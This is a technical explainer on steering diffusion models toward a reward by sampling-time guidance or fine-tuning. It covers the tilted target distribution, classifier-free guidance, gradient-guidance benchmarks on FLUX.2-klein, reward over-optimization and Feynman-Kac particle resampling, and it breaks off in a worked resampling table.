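# Steering diffusion models toward a reward: guidance at sampling time and fine-tuning of weights

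## How diffusion models sample, and the two places a reward can enter

A diffusion model generates images, video, molecules or protein structures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers train the model on a large collection of examples so that it produces new samples resembling them. Users often want more than resemblance, such as pictures that people like or proteins that bind tightly to a particular target. A reward expresses such a goal as a function r(x) that takes a finished sample x and returns a number, with higher numbers for better samples.

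There are two ways to steer a diffusion model toward high reward. Reward guidance changes the procedure that turns noise into a sample, without changing the network's weights. Reward fine-tuning trains the network further so that the ordinary procedure produces higher-reward samples. In theory, both aim at the same distribution of outputs, but in practice they differ considerably, mainly in who needs access to what.

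### Noise, the score and the sampler

Training starts by spoiling data. Take a clean sample x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise:

x_t = αx_0 + β·noise, with α² + β² = 1.

The index t marks the noise level. The sample ranges from almost clean when α is near 1 to almost pure noise when α is near 0. The probability density of noisy samples at level t is p_t.

The network learns the score, which is the gradient of log p_t: the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable fastest. This sounds like an odd thing to learn, but it amounts to denoising. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the identity that connects the two:

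score(x_t) = (α·E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t) / β².

Here E[x_0 | x_t] is the average of the clean samples that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t. A network that predicts the clean sample from a noisy one therefore provides the score, after a little arithmetic. The identity also explains how a network can learn the score of a density that nobody can write down. The developer draws the noise and so knows the right answer for every training example. The network learns to predict that noise by minimizing squared error, and the best prediction is a conditional average, which equals the score up to a known factor.

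A sampler is the procedure that uses the trained network to generate a sample. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly calls the network and takes a small step to a slightly lower noise level. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) describes the widely used DDPM sampler, in which each update rescales the current point, adds a multiple of the score and then adds fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical count for DDPM at 1,000 network calls per sample, though faster solvers need far fewer. The repeated calls make sampling slow, but they also make guidance possible, because anyone running the sampler can intervene between two calls.

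### One score, many samplers

The fresh noise is optional. Let s be time as the sampler experiences it, running from noise to data, and let the signal fade as α = e^(−t/2) during noising. Then every choice of η ≥ 0 in the following rule gives a valid sampler:

dx = [½x + ½(1 + η²)·score(x)] ds + η·dB,

where dB is a small draw of Gaussian noise with variance ds. Setting η = 0 gives a deterministic sampler, in which all the randomness sits in the starting point. Setting η = 1 gives a stochastic sampler, and DDPM is a version of it with finite steps.

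Changing η does not change the distribution of outputs, because raising it has two effects that cancel. The extra noise spreads the samples out, which changes the density at the rate (η²/2)·Δp_t, where Δ is the sum of second derivatives. The stronger pull along the score gathers them together again, which changes the density at the rate −(η²/2)·∇·(p_t·score). Since the score is the gradient of log p_t, the product p_t·score is the gradient of p_t, and the two rates sum to zero. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove the same thing for any fixed noise schedule, so η could also vary during sampling.

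For example, suppose the base model's clean samples are single numbers from the standard normal distribution N(0,1). Mixing a standard normal with standard normal noise gives another standard normal, so p_t is N(0,1) at every noise level and the score is −x. With η = 0 the rule becomes dx = (½x − ½x) ds = 0, so the sampler outputs the starting noise unchanged. With η = 1 it becomes dx = −½x ds + dB, a random walk with a pull toward zero. After a long run, its output is nearly independent of the starting noise, but both samplers produce the same distribution, N(0,1).

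So the distributions agree at each noise level, but the paths differ. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction between marginals (the distribution at each moment), which match, and transitions from one moment to the next, which differ. Lu cautions against swapping a stochastic sampler for a deterministic one without checking whether the argument relies on marginals or transitions. This matters for fine-tuning, where the link between starting noise and final sample helps determine whether the new weights work with every sampler. The cancellation also assumes an exact score and tiny steps. In practice, the network only approximates the score and the sampler takes a finite number of steps, so samplers differ somewhat in their output.

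### The distribution both methods aim at

Rewards for images are usually networks that score aesthetic quality, human preference or agreement with the prompt. For protein design, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions binding affinity and stability as rewards, with values from laboratory data, structure predictors or physics simulations.

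Maximizing r(x) and nothing else would be a poor plan. The best answer to that problem is the single highest-scoring x, over and over, whether or not it looks like anything the model learned. The usual target reweights the base model's own distribution:

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ is the reward strength. At λ = 0, the distribution is the same as the base model's. At λ = 1, if one sample scores a point higher than another, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of e, about 2.7. A sample with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability, however high its reward.

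The exponential looks arbitrary, but it solves a natural problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose someone wants a distribution q with high expected reward but charges it for drifting from the base model:

maximize E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ)·KL(q‖p_base).

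Lu proves in two lines that p* is the answer. Write out the divergence of q from p* and substitute the definition of p*:

KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p_base) − λE_q[r(x)] + log Z.

Rearranging gives λE_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p_base) = log Z − KL(q‖p*). The left side is the objective multiplied by λ. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p*) reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p*, so the objective is largest exactly when q = p*.

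Now give the N(0,1) model a reward, r(x) = −(x−1)²/2, which is highest at x = 1. Multiplying the two bell curves gives another bell curve:

p* = N(λ/(1+λ), 1/(1+λ)),

with the mean first and the variance second. For λ = 1 that is N(½, ½). The samples move halfway to the point of highest reward, and their variance halves. At λ = 9 the target is N(0.9, 0.1), nearly at the peak and much narrower. Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the general version, for Gaussian models in any number of dimensions. Their formulas carry 2λ where these carry λ, because they leave out the factor ½ in the reward.

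A few rival distributions show what the KL charge does at λ = 1:

| Distribution of samples | Expected reward | KL from N(0,1) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the base model | −1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| N(½, 1), shifted halfway | −0.625 | 0.125 | −0.750 |
| N(1, 1), shifted all the way | −0.500 | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| N(1, 0.01), almost always 1 | −0.005 | 2.308 | −2.313 |
| N(½, ½), the tilted distribution | −0.375 | 0.222 | −0.597 |

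The fourth row has nearly perfect reward but by far the worst total, because almost all of the base model's variety is lost. How much that loss matters depends on λ, which someone has to choose. Lu describes a trade-off in which a large λ risks collapse onto a few outputs or exploitation of flaws in the reward, while a small λ gives weak steering.

### What the reward adds to the score

A sampler follows a score, so sampling from p* requires the score of p* after noising. The reward is defined on finished samples only, and most of the sampler's steps happen long before there is a finished sample to judge. The bridge comes from noising the tilted distribution and collecting terms:

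p*_t(x_t) = (1/Z)·p_t(x_t)·E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

The density of noisy tilted samples is the old noisy density times an average. That average runs over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t, and it is large when many of them would score well. Its logarithm is the look-ahead value, a measure of how promising a half-finished sample is. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

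score of p*_t = base score + gradient of log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

All the influence of the reward is in the second term. Nothing about the base score has to change.

*VaLoP* (2026), which presents a guidance method, writes the same result as a small shift at each step in the model's estimate of the clean sample. This form is often easier to picture. In the notation used here, the estimate moves by β²/α times the gradient of the look-ahead value.

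In the running example every piece has a closed form. For the base model, the clean samples behind a given x_t follow N(αx_t, β²). Averaging exp(−λ(x_0−1)²/2) over that distribution and differentiating the logarithm gives the exact added term:

−λα(αx−1) / (1+λβ²).

For λ = 1 the added term is α(1−αx)/(1+β²). At the start of sampling, the term is close to 0 because α is, and a point that is almost pure noise carries hardly any information about its finished sample. At the end, α = 1 and β = 0, so the term is 1−x, which pulls x toward the point of highest reward. Adding the base score −x gives 1−2x, the score of the target distribution N(½, ½).

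At an intermediate point with α² = β² = ½ and x = 0, the base score and the model's guess at the clean sample are both 0. The added term is about 0.47, and it moves the guess to ⅓. If the deterministic sampler runs all the way with this term included, a start at −1 ends at about −0.21, whereas the base model would have left it at −1. A start at 1 ends at about 1.21. In general, a start at z ends at ½ + 0.71z, and these endpoints have exactly the mean and variance of the target.

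The two families of methods use this sum differently. The most direct form of guidance computes the second term at every step of every run and adds it to the network's output. Other guidance methods use the look-ahead value to decide which of several partial samples to keep. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the network outputs the sum itself, so an ordinary sampler can follow it without calling the reward. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing guidance as acting only at sampling time and fine-tuning as seeking a similar goal through an extra phase of training.

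Several recent papers support the idea of a common target. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses value functions both to steer a sampler and to train weights. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) unifies a range of fine-tuning methods in a framework where the ideal correction to the original score is the gradient of a value function. It distinguishes this ideal from the correction a method actually trains on, which is an estimate with its own weighting across noise levels. Uehara and colleagues describe the tilted distribution as the implicit target of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but add that optimization and approximation errors make real training runs depart from it. Guidance is also inexact, because nobody can compute the look-ahead value exactly outside toy examples, and Dandapanthula and Boffi trace over-aggressive steering to the usual estimate. The common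 target is therefore best treated as a standard for comparing methods, and two methods that share it can still produce quite different samples.

The distinction between guidance and fine-tuning is also slightly blurred. Jiao and colleagues train an extra score on reward-weighted data and, while sampling, add a multiple of the difference between it and the original score. This requires training, but it counts as guidance under the definition used here because the base model's weights don't change.

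### Who has to hold what

Steering a diffusion model toward a reward involves three roles. The developer holds the model's weights. The reward owner holds the reward, which may be a public preference scorer or a predictor built on private laboratory data. The downstream user runs the sampler. A company that serves images from its own website may fill all three roles. Different parties fill them when a developer publishes weights for download, or when a drug company has an excellent predictor of binding affinity but no diffusion model of its own.

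Guidance uses the reward in every sampling run. The downstream user's sampler must be able to evaluate the reward and, for the direct form, obtain its gradient, so the reward owner has to share the reward or answer queries during sampling. The user also needs access to the intermediate steps, which a service that returns only finished images does not provide. However, whoever runs the sampler can change λ, swap the reward or drop it from one run to the next.

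Fine-tuning requires access to both the weights and the reward only during training. Afterwards, the user needs the new weights and a sampler, and the reward owner can keep the reward private, though someone may be able to recover some of it from the weights. However, as *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out, post-training ties each reward to one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), so someone must repeat the run for every model, reward and new version. The user also gets a single value of λ that someone else chose.

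For any particular system, it helps to ask whether someone changed the weights or the sampling procedure, and who had to have the weights, the reward and the sampler for the change to work. It also helps to ask what each party disclosed to the others and who can still adjust the result afterwards. The last question is easy to forget. For example, a guidance term for safety is a sampler setting, so anyone who downloads a model published with one can change it or turn it off.

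### Classifier-free guidance

One form of guidance is so common in image generators that it is easy to mistake it for the whole subject. Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to make a model follow its prompt more closely. During training the developer replaces the prompt with an empty token some of the time, typically in 10% of cases according to Lai and colleagues, so that a single network learns both a prompted score and an unprompted one. The sampler then calls the network both ways at each step and uses

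score(x_t) + ω·[score(x_t, c) − score(x_t)],

where c is the prompt and ω the guidance weight. At ω = 1 this is simply the prompted score. Above 1 it extrapolates, starting from the unprompted output and going past the prompted one, which usually buys closer agreement with the prompt at the cost of variety.

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals the gradient of log p(c | x_t), the log-probability that a noisy sample belongs to the prompt. The reward here is therefore log p(c | x_0), which measures how well the finished sample fits a prompt of the kind the developer trained on. Jiao and colleagues prove that the method lowers the average of 1/p(c | x_0), which also depends on fit to the prompt. The formula includes a high aesthetic score or a high binding affinity only if someone has already labelled the training data with it.

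Even for its own reward, classifier-free guidance samples from the tilted distribution only at ω = 1. Lu attributes this to the order of two operations. Classifier-free guidance averages p(c | x_0) over the possible clean samples and then raises the result to the power ω, whereas the exact tilt raises it to the power first and then averages. In the running example, let p(c | x_0) = exp(−(x_0−1)²/2), so that the prompt's reward is the familiar r(x), and set ω = 2. The correct added term for λ = 2 has 1+2β² in its denominator, but classifier-free guidance has 1+β², so it pushes too hard at every noise level except the last. The target is N(0.67, 0.33). Solving the equations with the extrapolated score gives N(0.81, 0.25) for the deterministic sampler and N(0.75, 0.29) for the stochastic one with η = 1. Both have too high a mean and too little variance. The two results also differ from each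 other, because the cancellation that made η irrelevant works only when the sampler follows the true score of the density it is moving through.

Classifier-free guidance compares two outputs that the network already produces. The network has no such pair for a scorer that someone builds after the model is finished. Users can still combine this guidance with a reward by adding a further term to the prompted score, but that term has to come from the scorer itself.

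## Adding reward gradients while sampling

The most direct way to use a reward during sampling is to compute its gradient at every step and move the partly denoised sample in the direction that increases the reward. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on FLUX.2-klein, a pair of open-weight text-to-image models from Black Forest Labs with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The company distilled both models (trained them to imitate a slower sampler) so that they need only four sampling steps and no classifier-free guidance.

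The rewards were two public scorers. PickScore is a network trained on people's choices between images, and it takes the prompt into account. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates only how good a picture looks.

### One guided step

A guided step has four parts:

1. **Predict the clean image.** The sampler calls the network on the noisy sample x_t to estimate E[x_0 | x_t], the average of the clean images that could lie behind it. FLUX.2-klein is a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, and its network predicts the noise minus the clean image. If x_t is a mixture of (1−t) parts clean image and t parts noise, subtracting t times the network's output leaves the clean estimate. Dividing the mixture by √((1−t)² + t²) gives the α and β used here.
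2. **Score it.** FLUX.2-klein works on a compressed version of the image, so a decoder first expands the estimate into pixels. The reward network then scores the picture.
3. **Backpropagate.** The software works backward through the reward network, the decoder and every layer of the generator to find how each number in x_t affects the score.
4. **Shift the sample.** The sampler takes its ordinary step and adds a multiple of that gradient.

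In symbols, with x̂_0 for the predicted clean image and g for a strength that the user chooses,

new x = ordinary step + g·∇r(x̂_0(x_t)).

This form comes from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for reconstructing images from blurred or incomplete measurements. In DPS, the "reward" is how well the image fits the measurement. Replacing that reward with a preference score gives reward guidance.

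The third part, the backward pass through the generator, is the slowest. With DPS, it took 1.13 of the 2.75 seconds per image on the 4B model and about half the total time on the 9B model. An unguided image on the 4B model took about 0.6 seconds.

The shift can also harm the image. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, point out that a reward gradient has structure that the sampler's fresh Gaussian noise lacks. Adding the gradient moves the sample to places the network rarely saw in training, and over many steps the errors can build up. Their method adjusts the gradient until its statistics look like those of Gaussian noise, then blends it with real noise:

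√ρ·(adjusted gradient) + √(1−ρ)·(fresh noise).

The square roots keep the total variance at one, and ρ sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler uses this blend in place of the usual fresh noise.

### Stopping the gradient at the attention logits

RadAG shortens the backward pass by computing the gradient of the reward only as far back as the attention logits of one late block in the generator. This is the fourth block from the end of 25 in the 4B model and the fifth from the end of 32 in the 9B model. Inside each block, attention lets every patch of the image draw on other patches and on the words of the prompt. The attention logits are the raw numbers that determine how much each patch draws on each of the others.

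Since this gradient never reaches x_t, it can't tell the sampler which way to shift x_t. RadAG gets a direction by making the prediction worse on purpose. It moves the logits a little way against the gradient and reruns the last few blocks from a stored intermediate result. This gives a second prediction with a lower reward, and the sampler extrapolates away from it:

prediction + w·(prediction − worse prediction).

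Classifier-free guidance has the same form, with the unprompted output in place of the worse prediction. Jeon and Kim prove that, in the limit of small changes to the logits, if the worse prediction lowers the reward by Δ, the extrapolation raises it by about w·Δ. In practice, they tuned the size of the change on 100 separate captions.

Attention may be a good place to intervene because it links patches of the same object. For a patch on an object, Jeon and Kim measured which other patches' logits most influenced PickScore. About 55% of the most influential ones lay on the same object, though objects covered only 15% of the image on average. The logits don't seem essential, because applying the same method to other quantities inside the attention layer worked about as well. The choice of block mattered more, since moving from the thirteenth-to-last block to the fourth-to-last raised PickScore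 from 24.5 to 25.3 and cut the time from 2.4 to 1.9 seconds.

The table gives average scores over 5,000 captions, and times for PickScore guidance on one NVIDIA RTX A6000.

| Method | PickScore, 4B | PickScore, 9B | Aesthetic, 4B | Aesthetic, 9B | Seconds, 4B | Seconds, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 23.07 | 5.29 | 5.40 | 0.61 | – |
| DPS | 23.03 | 23.21 | 5.34 | 5.43 | 2.75 | 4.66 |
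| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 24.65 | 6.38 | 6.26 | 3.29 | 5.33 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 25.48 | 6.52 | 6.62 | 1.91 | 2.80 |

RadAG reached the highest reward in all four settings and took 30–65% less time than the other reward-based methods. The time saving was smallest against DPS on the 4B model and largest on the 9B model against a gradient-free method that draws five candidates at each step and keeps the best. RadAG's peak memory use was about the same as that of DPS.

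DPS did surprisingly badly here, gaining only 0.14 points of PickScore. Four steps may be too few for the reward gradient to have much effect. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 25 steps, DPS gained about 1.3 points.

RadAG's lead also depends on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FreeDoM, a gradient method that repeats some of its guided steps, reached a PickScore of 25.6, compared with 25.3 for RadAG, but took 17.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.5. On SDXL, an older model with a different architecture, RadAG scored below DPS, NoiseTilt and FreeDoM. It also took about as long as DPS, because the best block was in the middle of the network and the backward pass still had to cross the whole second half.

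### Scoring the predicted clean sample

The theory calls for the gradient of the look-ahead value, log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t], but DPS, NoiseTilt and RadAG compute a different gradient. The usual shortcut replaces the look-ahead value with λ r(E[x_0 | x_t]), the reward of a single predicted image, which takes one network call. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, note that sampling many clean images from each x_t would remove the bias, but that backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory.

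The average of many plausible images may not be a plausible image. If a noisy sample could still become a dog on the left or a dog on the right, the average is a blur with two faint dogs, and its reward is a poor guide to the reward of either outcome. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) reports that, in a test on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the predicted clean samples were accurate at low noise, but the resulting value estimates were "essentially random" at high noise.

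In the running example, with base model N(0,1) and reward −(x−1)²/2, the predicted clean sample is αx, so the shortcut adds −λα(αx−1) to the score. This is 1+λβ² times the exact term. With λ = 4, that factor is 4.6 early in sampling, when β² = 0.9, and it shrinks to 1 as the noise disappears. The shortcut therefore exaggerates the term most when x_t contains the least information about the finished sample.

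Solving the sampler's equations with the shortcut in place shows where the samples end up. For λ = 4:

| Distribution of samples | Mean | Variance | Expected reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Tilted distribution (the target) | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Shortcut, stochastic sampler (η = 1) | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 1.08 |
| Shortcut, deterministic sampler (η = 0) | 1.28 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 2.33 |

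Both versions of the shortcut get a higher expected reward than the correct distribution, so they look better if you measure only reward, but their samples vary too little. With the deterministic sampler, the variance is less than a tenth of what it should be, and nearly all the samples land beyond the point of highest reward. This happens because the shortcut pushes x toward 1/α, where αx equals 1. Early in sampling, α is small, so 1/α is much larger than 1, and the rest of the run only partly brings the samples back.

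Something similar seems to happen with real images. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) examines DPS on 512×512 images and concludes that DPS comes closer to finding the most probable image given the measurement than to sampling from the possible images.

The shortcut makes two approximations, which can affect the guidance by different amounts. It averages rewards instead of exponentials of rewards, and it then replaces the average reward with the reward of the average sample. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) shows that the second approximation causes an error of at most half the reward's curvature times the total variance of the clean samples that could have produced x_t. In the running example, this error is β²/2 for every x, so it has no gradient and doesn't affect the guidance. The whole factor of 1+λβ² comes from dropping the exponential.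 The exponential gives extra weight to samples with high rewards, which raises the value most at points far from the peak. The exact look-ahead value therefore falls off more gently than the shortcut's estimate.

One remedy is to account for the missing variance. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a smoothed threshold as the reward and widens it by the estimated variance of the clean samples that could have produced x_t. It also increases the guidance gradually from zero at pure noise. The same widening is exact in the running example, where exp(λ r) is a bell curve with variance 1/λ and increasing that variance to 1/λ + β² gives the correct term, but for images the added variance has to be estimated.

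Ouyang and colleagues learn the look-ahead value instead. They train a separate network with a squared-error loss to predict exp(λ r(x_0)) from the noisy sample, and the sampler adds the gradient of the prediction's logarithm. This takes some training but does not change the image model's weights.

### When exact steering is feasible

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) determines whether a better algorithm could eliminate the error for rewards of the form r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, where A is a symmetric matrix and b a vector. It assumes that the algorithm can query the exact score of the base model at every noise level, and that the model's samples have bounded size. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

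**Linear rewards (A = 0) are easy.** An example is the total brightness of an image. The exact score of the noised tilted distribution is

λb/α + base score(x + (β²/α)·λb).

The sampler evaluates the original network at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. It needs no backpropagation or approximation. Moitra and colleagues remark that earlier work seems to have missed this simple result.

**Positive quadratic rewards can be sampled efficiently if A has low rank.** These rewards favor samples far from the origin in a few directions, as a novelty bonus might. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform rewrites exp(½‖Lx‖²) as a weighted average of exp(zᵀLx) over Gaussian vectors z, so the quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The algorithm lays a grid over the values of z, estimates each one's weight, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and runs the linear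 sampler. The grid's dimension equals the rank of A, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the rank. At full rank the problem is intractable in the worst case, because an efficient sampler could solve MAX-CUT, a standard hard problem about dividing the nodes of a network into two groups.

**Negative quadratic rewards can be hard even at rank one.** The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. The base model produces random lists of +1s and −1s, one sign for each number, and the reward penalizes the square of the signed sum. The reward is highest when the sum is zero, which happens exactly when the signs describe an equal split. If such a split exists, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on equal splits, so a single accurate sample almost always solves the problem. The problem is NP-hard, and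 computer scientists generally think no efficient algorithm can solve it.

The hard instances in this last result need a matrix with exponentially large entries, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the entries. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist but leave the question open. The full-rank positive case does not have this gap.

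The negative case matters in practice because the standard reward for reconstructing an image from noisy linear measurements is a negative quadratic. The reward in the running example is also a negative quadratic, but it is easy to steer toward because the base model is a single bell curve, whereas the base models in the hard instances spread their probability over an enormous number of separate points. Real image models are somewhere in between, and PickScore is much more complicated than any quadratic. Because hard instances exist, no efficient method can be exact for every model and reward, including fine-tuning followed by ordinary sampling. Methods can only do well by exploiting structure in the particular model or reward.

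Even in the easy cases, a trained network may be less accurate under steering. It is accurate on average over the samples it normally sees, and steering moves the sampler away from those. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of these errors open.

### Over-optimization with frozen weights

Even exact sampling from the tilted distribution can produce poor images if the reward is inaccurate. A reward network is reliable on images similar to its training data, but following its gradient is an efficient way to find images unlike that data. This leads to reward over-optimization, in which the score rises while the quality or variety it was meant to measure falls.

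*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes one way reward gradients can degrade images. Reward networks tend to be oversensitive to fine texture, so following their gradients often adds high-frequency noise rather than improving the content. The paper's example is direct noise optimization (DNO), which keeps the weights frozen and repeatedly adjusts the sampler's noise to raise the reward of the finished image. As the optimization went on, PickScore rose, but unnatural patterns appeared in the textures.

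*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives starker examples, also with DNO. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was for aesthetics, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. When the reward was for darkness, it produced almost completely black images and lost the white cat in the prompt. Limiting how far the noise can move doesn't reliably prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. *MIRA* instead penalizes drift in the output images, and people preferred its results to those of DNO and similar methods in about 80% of comparisons.

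DNO optimizes each image over dozens of complete sampling runs, so it is much more aggressive than a single guided run. The evidence on step-by-step guidance is milder, but it points the same way:

- Ouyang and colleagues guided SDXL with PickScore and found the strength hard to set. Weak guidance changed almost nothing, and strong guidance produced visible artifacts.
- In Jeon and Kim's tests, FreeDoM raised the aesthetic score on the 4B model from 5.29 to 6.15, but lowered ImageReward, a preference score that it wasn't optimizing, from 1.07 to 1.03.
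- Hwang and colleagues generated 20 guided images per prompt and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. Compared with a single guided image, the aesthetic score went up from 7.45 to 7.97, while ImageReward fell from 1.26 to 1.17. A measure of agreement with the prompt dropped slightly below that of the unguided model.
- RadAG also steered a video model toward clips that loop, with a reward for matching the first and last frames. The mismatch fell by more than 90%, but movement between neighboring frames dropped to about 42% of its usual level. Slowing everything down is an easy way to make a loop.

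In RadAG's own tests on FLUX.2-klein, however, with PickScore as the reward on the 4B model, ImageReward rose from 1.07 to 1.20, and the other two preference and prompt-matching scores also rose. These gains are only partly reassuring, because scorers trained on similar data may miss the same flaws.

Researchers often say that guidance is less prone to over-optimization than fine-tuning. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), for example, says so in its introduction and cites three earlier papers. One reason to believe this is that each guided run starts afresh from the base model, whereas fine-tuning accumulates thousands of updates toward the reward and can lose diversity. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimization in fine-tuning partly to an objective that favors a few high-reward outputs, but also to brittle gradients from the reward network,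 which guidance uses too.

Guidance may also look safer than fine-tuning because it often raises the reward less. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, a KL penalty mostly delays over-optimization. Its runs with and without the penalty exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached similar scores. If over-optimization depends mainly on the score reached, a gain of 0.14 PickScore points is a weak test of whether a method resists it, and a fair comparison should be made at equal reward.

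A benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues comes close to comparing guidance with fine-tuning at the same reward. Their guidance network and SPO, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, scored 23.08 and 23.06 respectively on PickScore, 1.06 and 1.08 on ImageReward, and 6.45 and 6.36 on aesthetics. The comparison is rough because the guidance network steered a one-step variant of SDXL, but it gives no sign that guidance is much safer at the same reward. A better-supported advantage of guidance is that a user who notices artifacts can turn it down for the next image.

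### Who has to cooperate

Gradient guidance requires the model's weights, a differentiable reward and a modified sampler. Jeon and Kim could use it on FLUX.2-klein without asking anyone's permission because the weights and both scorers were public. A service that returned only the network's output at each step would not have been enough, because DPS backpropagates through the whole network and RadAG changes the attention inside one of its blocks.

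Gradient guidance also requires a differentiable reward. Uehara and colleagues observe that many useful rewards for images and text are differentiable, but many in molecular design are not, because they come from physics simulations or from features such as molecular fingerprints. Non-differentiable rewards call for methods that select among partial samples using scores alone.

A differentiable reward must also accept the generator's output. This is simple for images, since the decoder outputs pixels, which any image scorer can process, but harder for text. *TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) guides a text diffusion model by feeding its unfinished word probabilities into a reward model. This works only if both models divide text into the same tokens, so the team trained its own reward model from Mistral-7B, the language model it had also used to build the generator.

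If the reward is private, its owner can either give the user a copy or run a service that receives the predicted clean image at each step and returns the gradient of the reward with respect to the image's pixels. The user can then continue the backward pass through the decoder and generator. On FLUX.2-klein this would take four exchanges per image. With a service, the owner would not have to share the reward network but would have to keep the service online for as long as anyone wanted to use it, and each gradient would reveal more about the reward than a single score does.

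A user with access to the reward can also guide a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Hwang and colleagues did this with a version of FLUX fine-tuned on human-preference rewards. Fine-tuning had raised PickScore from 20.5 to 21.7 (in the units used above). Adding NoiseTilt and again keeping the best of several images raised it to 25.5.

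## Selecting among partial samples

Gradient guidance pushes a single sample toward higher reward. Another approach is to generate several samples and keep those with high rewards, which requires only the reward's scores.

The simplest version is best-of-n, which runs the ordinary sampler n times, scores the finished samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n can't drift far from the base model. Ignoring ties, the selected sample's density is n·F^(n−1) times the base density, where F is the fraction of base samples that score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over selected samples gives a KL divergence from the base model of log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and only 1.84 for n = 16.

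Best-of-n needs many samples to find anything rare. If 0.3% of the base model's samples have some property, it takes about 230 samples to have an even chance of getting one. Best-of-n also finishes every sample, including those that were clearly going wrong halfway through.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman-Kac steering, which avoids some of this waste by selecting among partly denoised samples. The method is named after a formula from mathematical physics that involves weighted averages over random paths.

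### The algorithm

1. Start k particles from independent noise and run the base model's sampler on each.
2. At a few scheduled steps, predict the clean sample behind each particle and score the prediction with the reward.
3. Convert the scores into weights, using a function known as a potential. Draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies promising particles and drops poor ones.
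4. Continue sampling from the survivors until the next scheduled step. At the end, return the particle with the highest reward.

The sampler has to be stochastic, because a deterministic one would turn two copies of a particle into the same image. Fresh noise at each step makes the copies diverge.

In the main image experiments, Singhal and colleagues used four particles and 100 sampling steps, with ImageReward as the reward and λ = 10. They scored the particles with 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps remaining. That makes 20 reward evaluations per run, compared with four for best-of-4. The extra evaluations hardly matter when the reward is a small scoring network, but they would if each one required an hour-long simulation.

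### Why selection targets the tilted distribution

Consider the whole path of a particle from pure noise to the finished sample x_0. The base sampler produces each path with some probability p_base(path). Now weight each path by the product of its potentials, and choose the potentials so that

product of potentials = exp(λ r(x_0)).

The weighted distribution over paths is then p_base(path)·exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z. The weight depends only on the path's endpoint x_0, so summing over all paths that end at the same x_0 gives the tilted distribution, p_base(x_0)·exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z.

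Resampling replaces the particles' weights with copies. A particle with weight w gets k·w/(sum of weights) copies on average, where k is the number of particles drawn. All the particles can then have equal weight, and the population still represents the same distribution.

Many potentials satisfy the product condition. The difference potential is exp(λ·(current score − previous score)), with the score before the first check counted as zero. Multiplying these potentials along a path cancels every intermediate score and leaves only the final reward. The max potential is exp(λ·(highest score so far)), and the potential at the end of the run divides out the earlier ones. Best-of-n is close to a third choice, in which every potential is 1 until the final step.

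The intermediate scores don't have to be accurate, because they cancel. Gradient guidance also scores the predicted clean sample, and this shortcut biases it. Here, later weights correct the errors, and the particles converge to the tilted distribution as their number, k, grows, though four particles may not approximate it well. Returning the highest-scoring particle instead of a random one also skews the output toward higher rewards than the tilted distribution would give.

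### One resampling step

Suppose four particles reach the first check with λ = 2 and these invented scores:

| Particle | Score | Weight, exp(2·score) | Chance of filling each place | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.49 | 13% | 0.5 |
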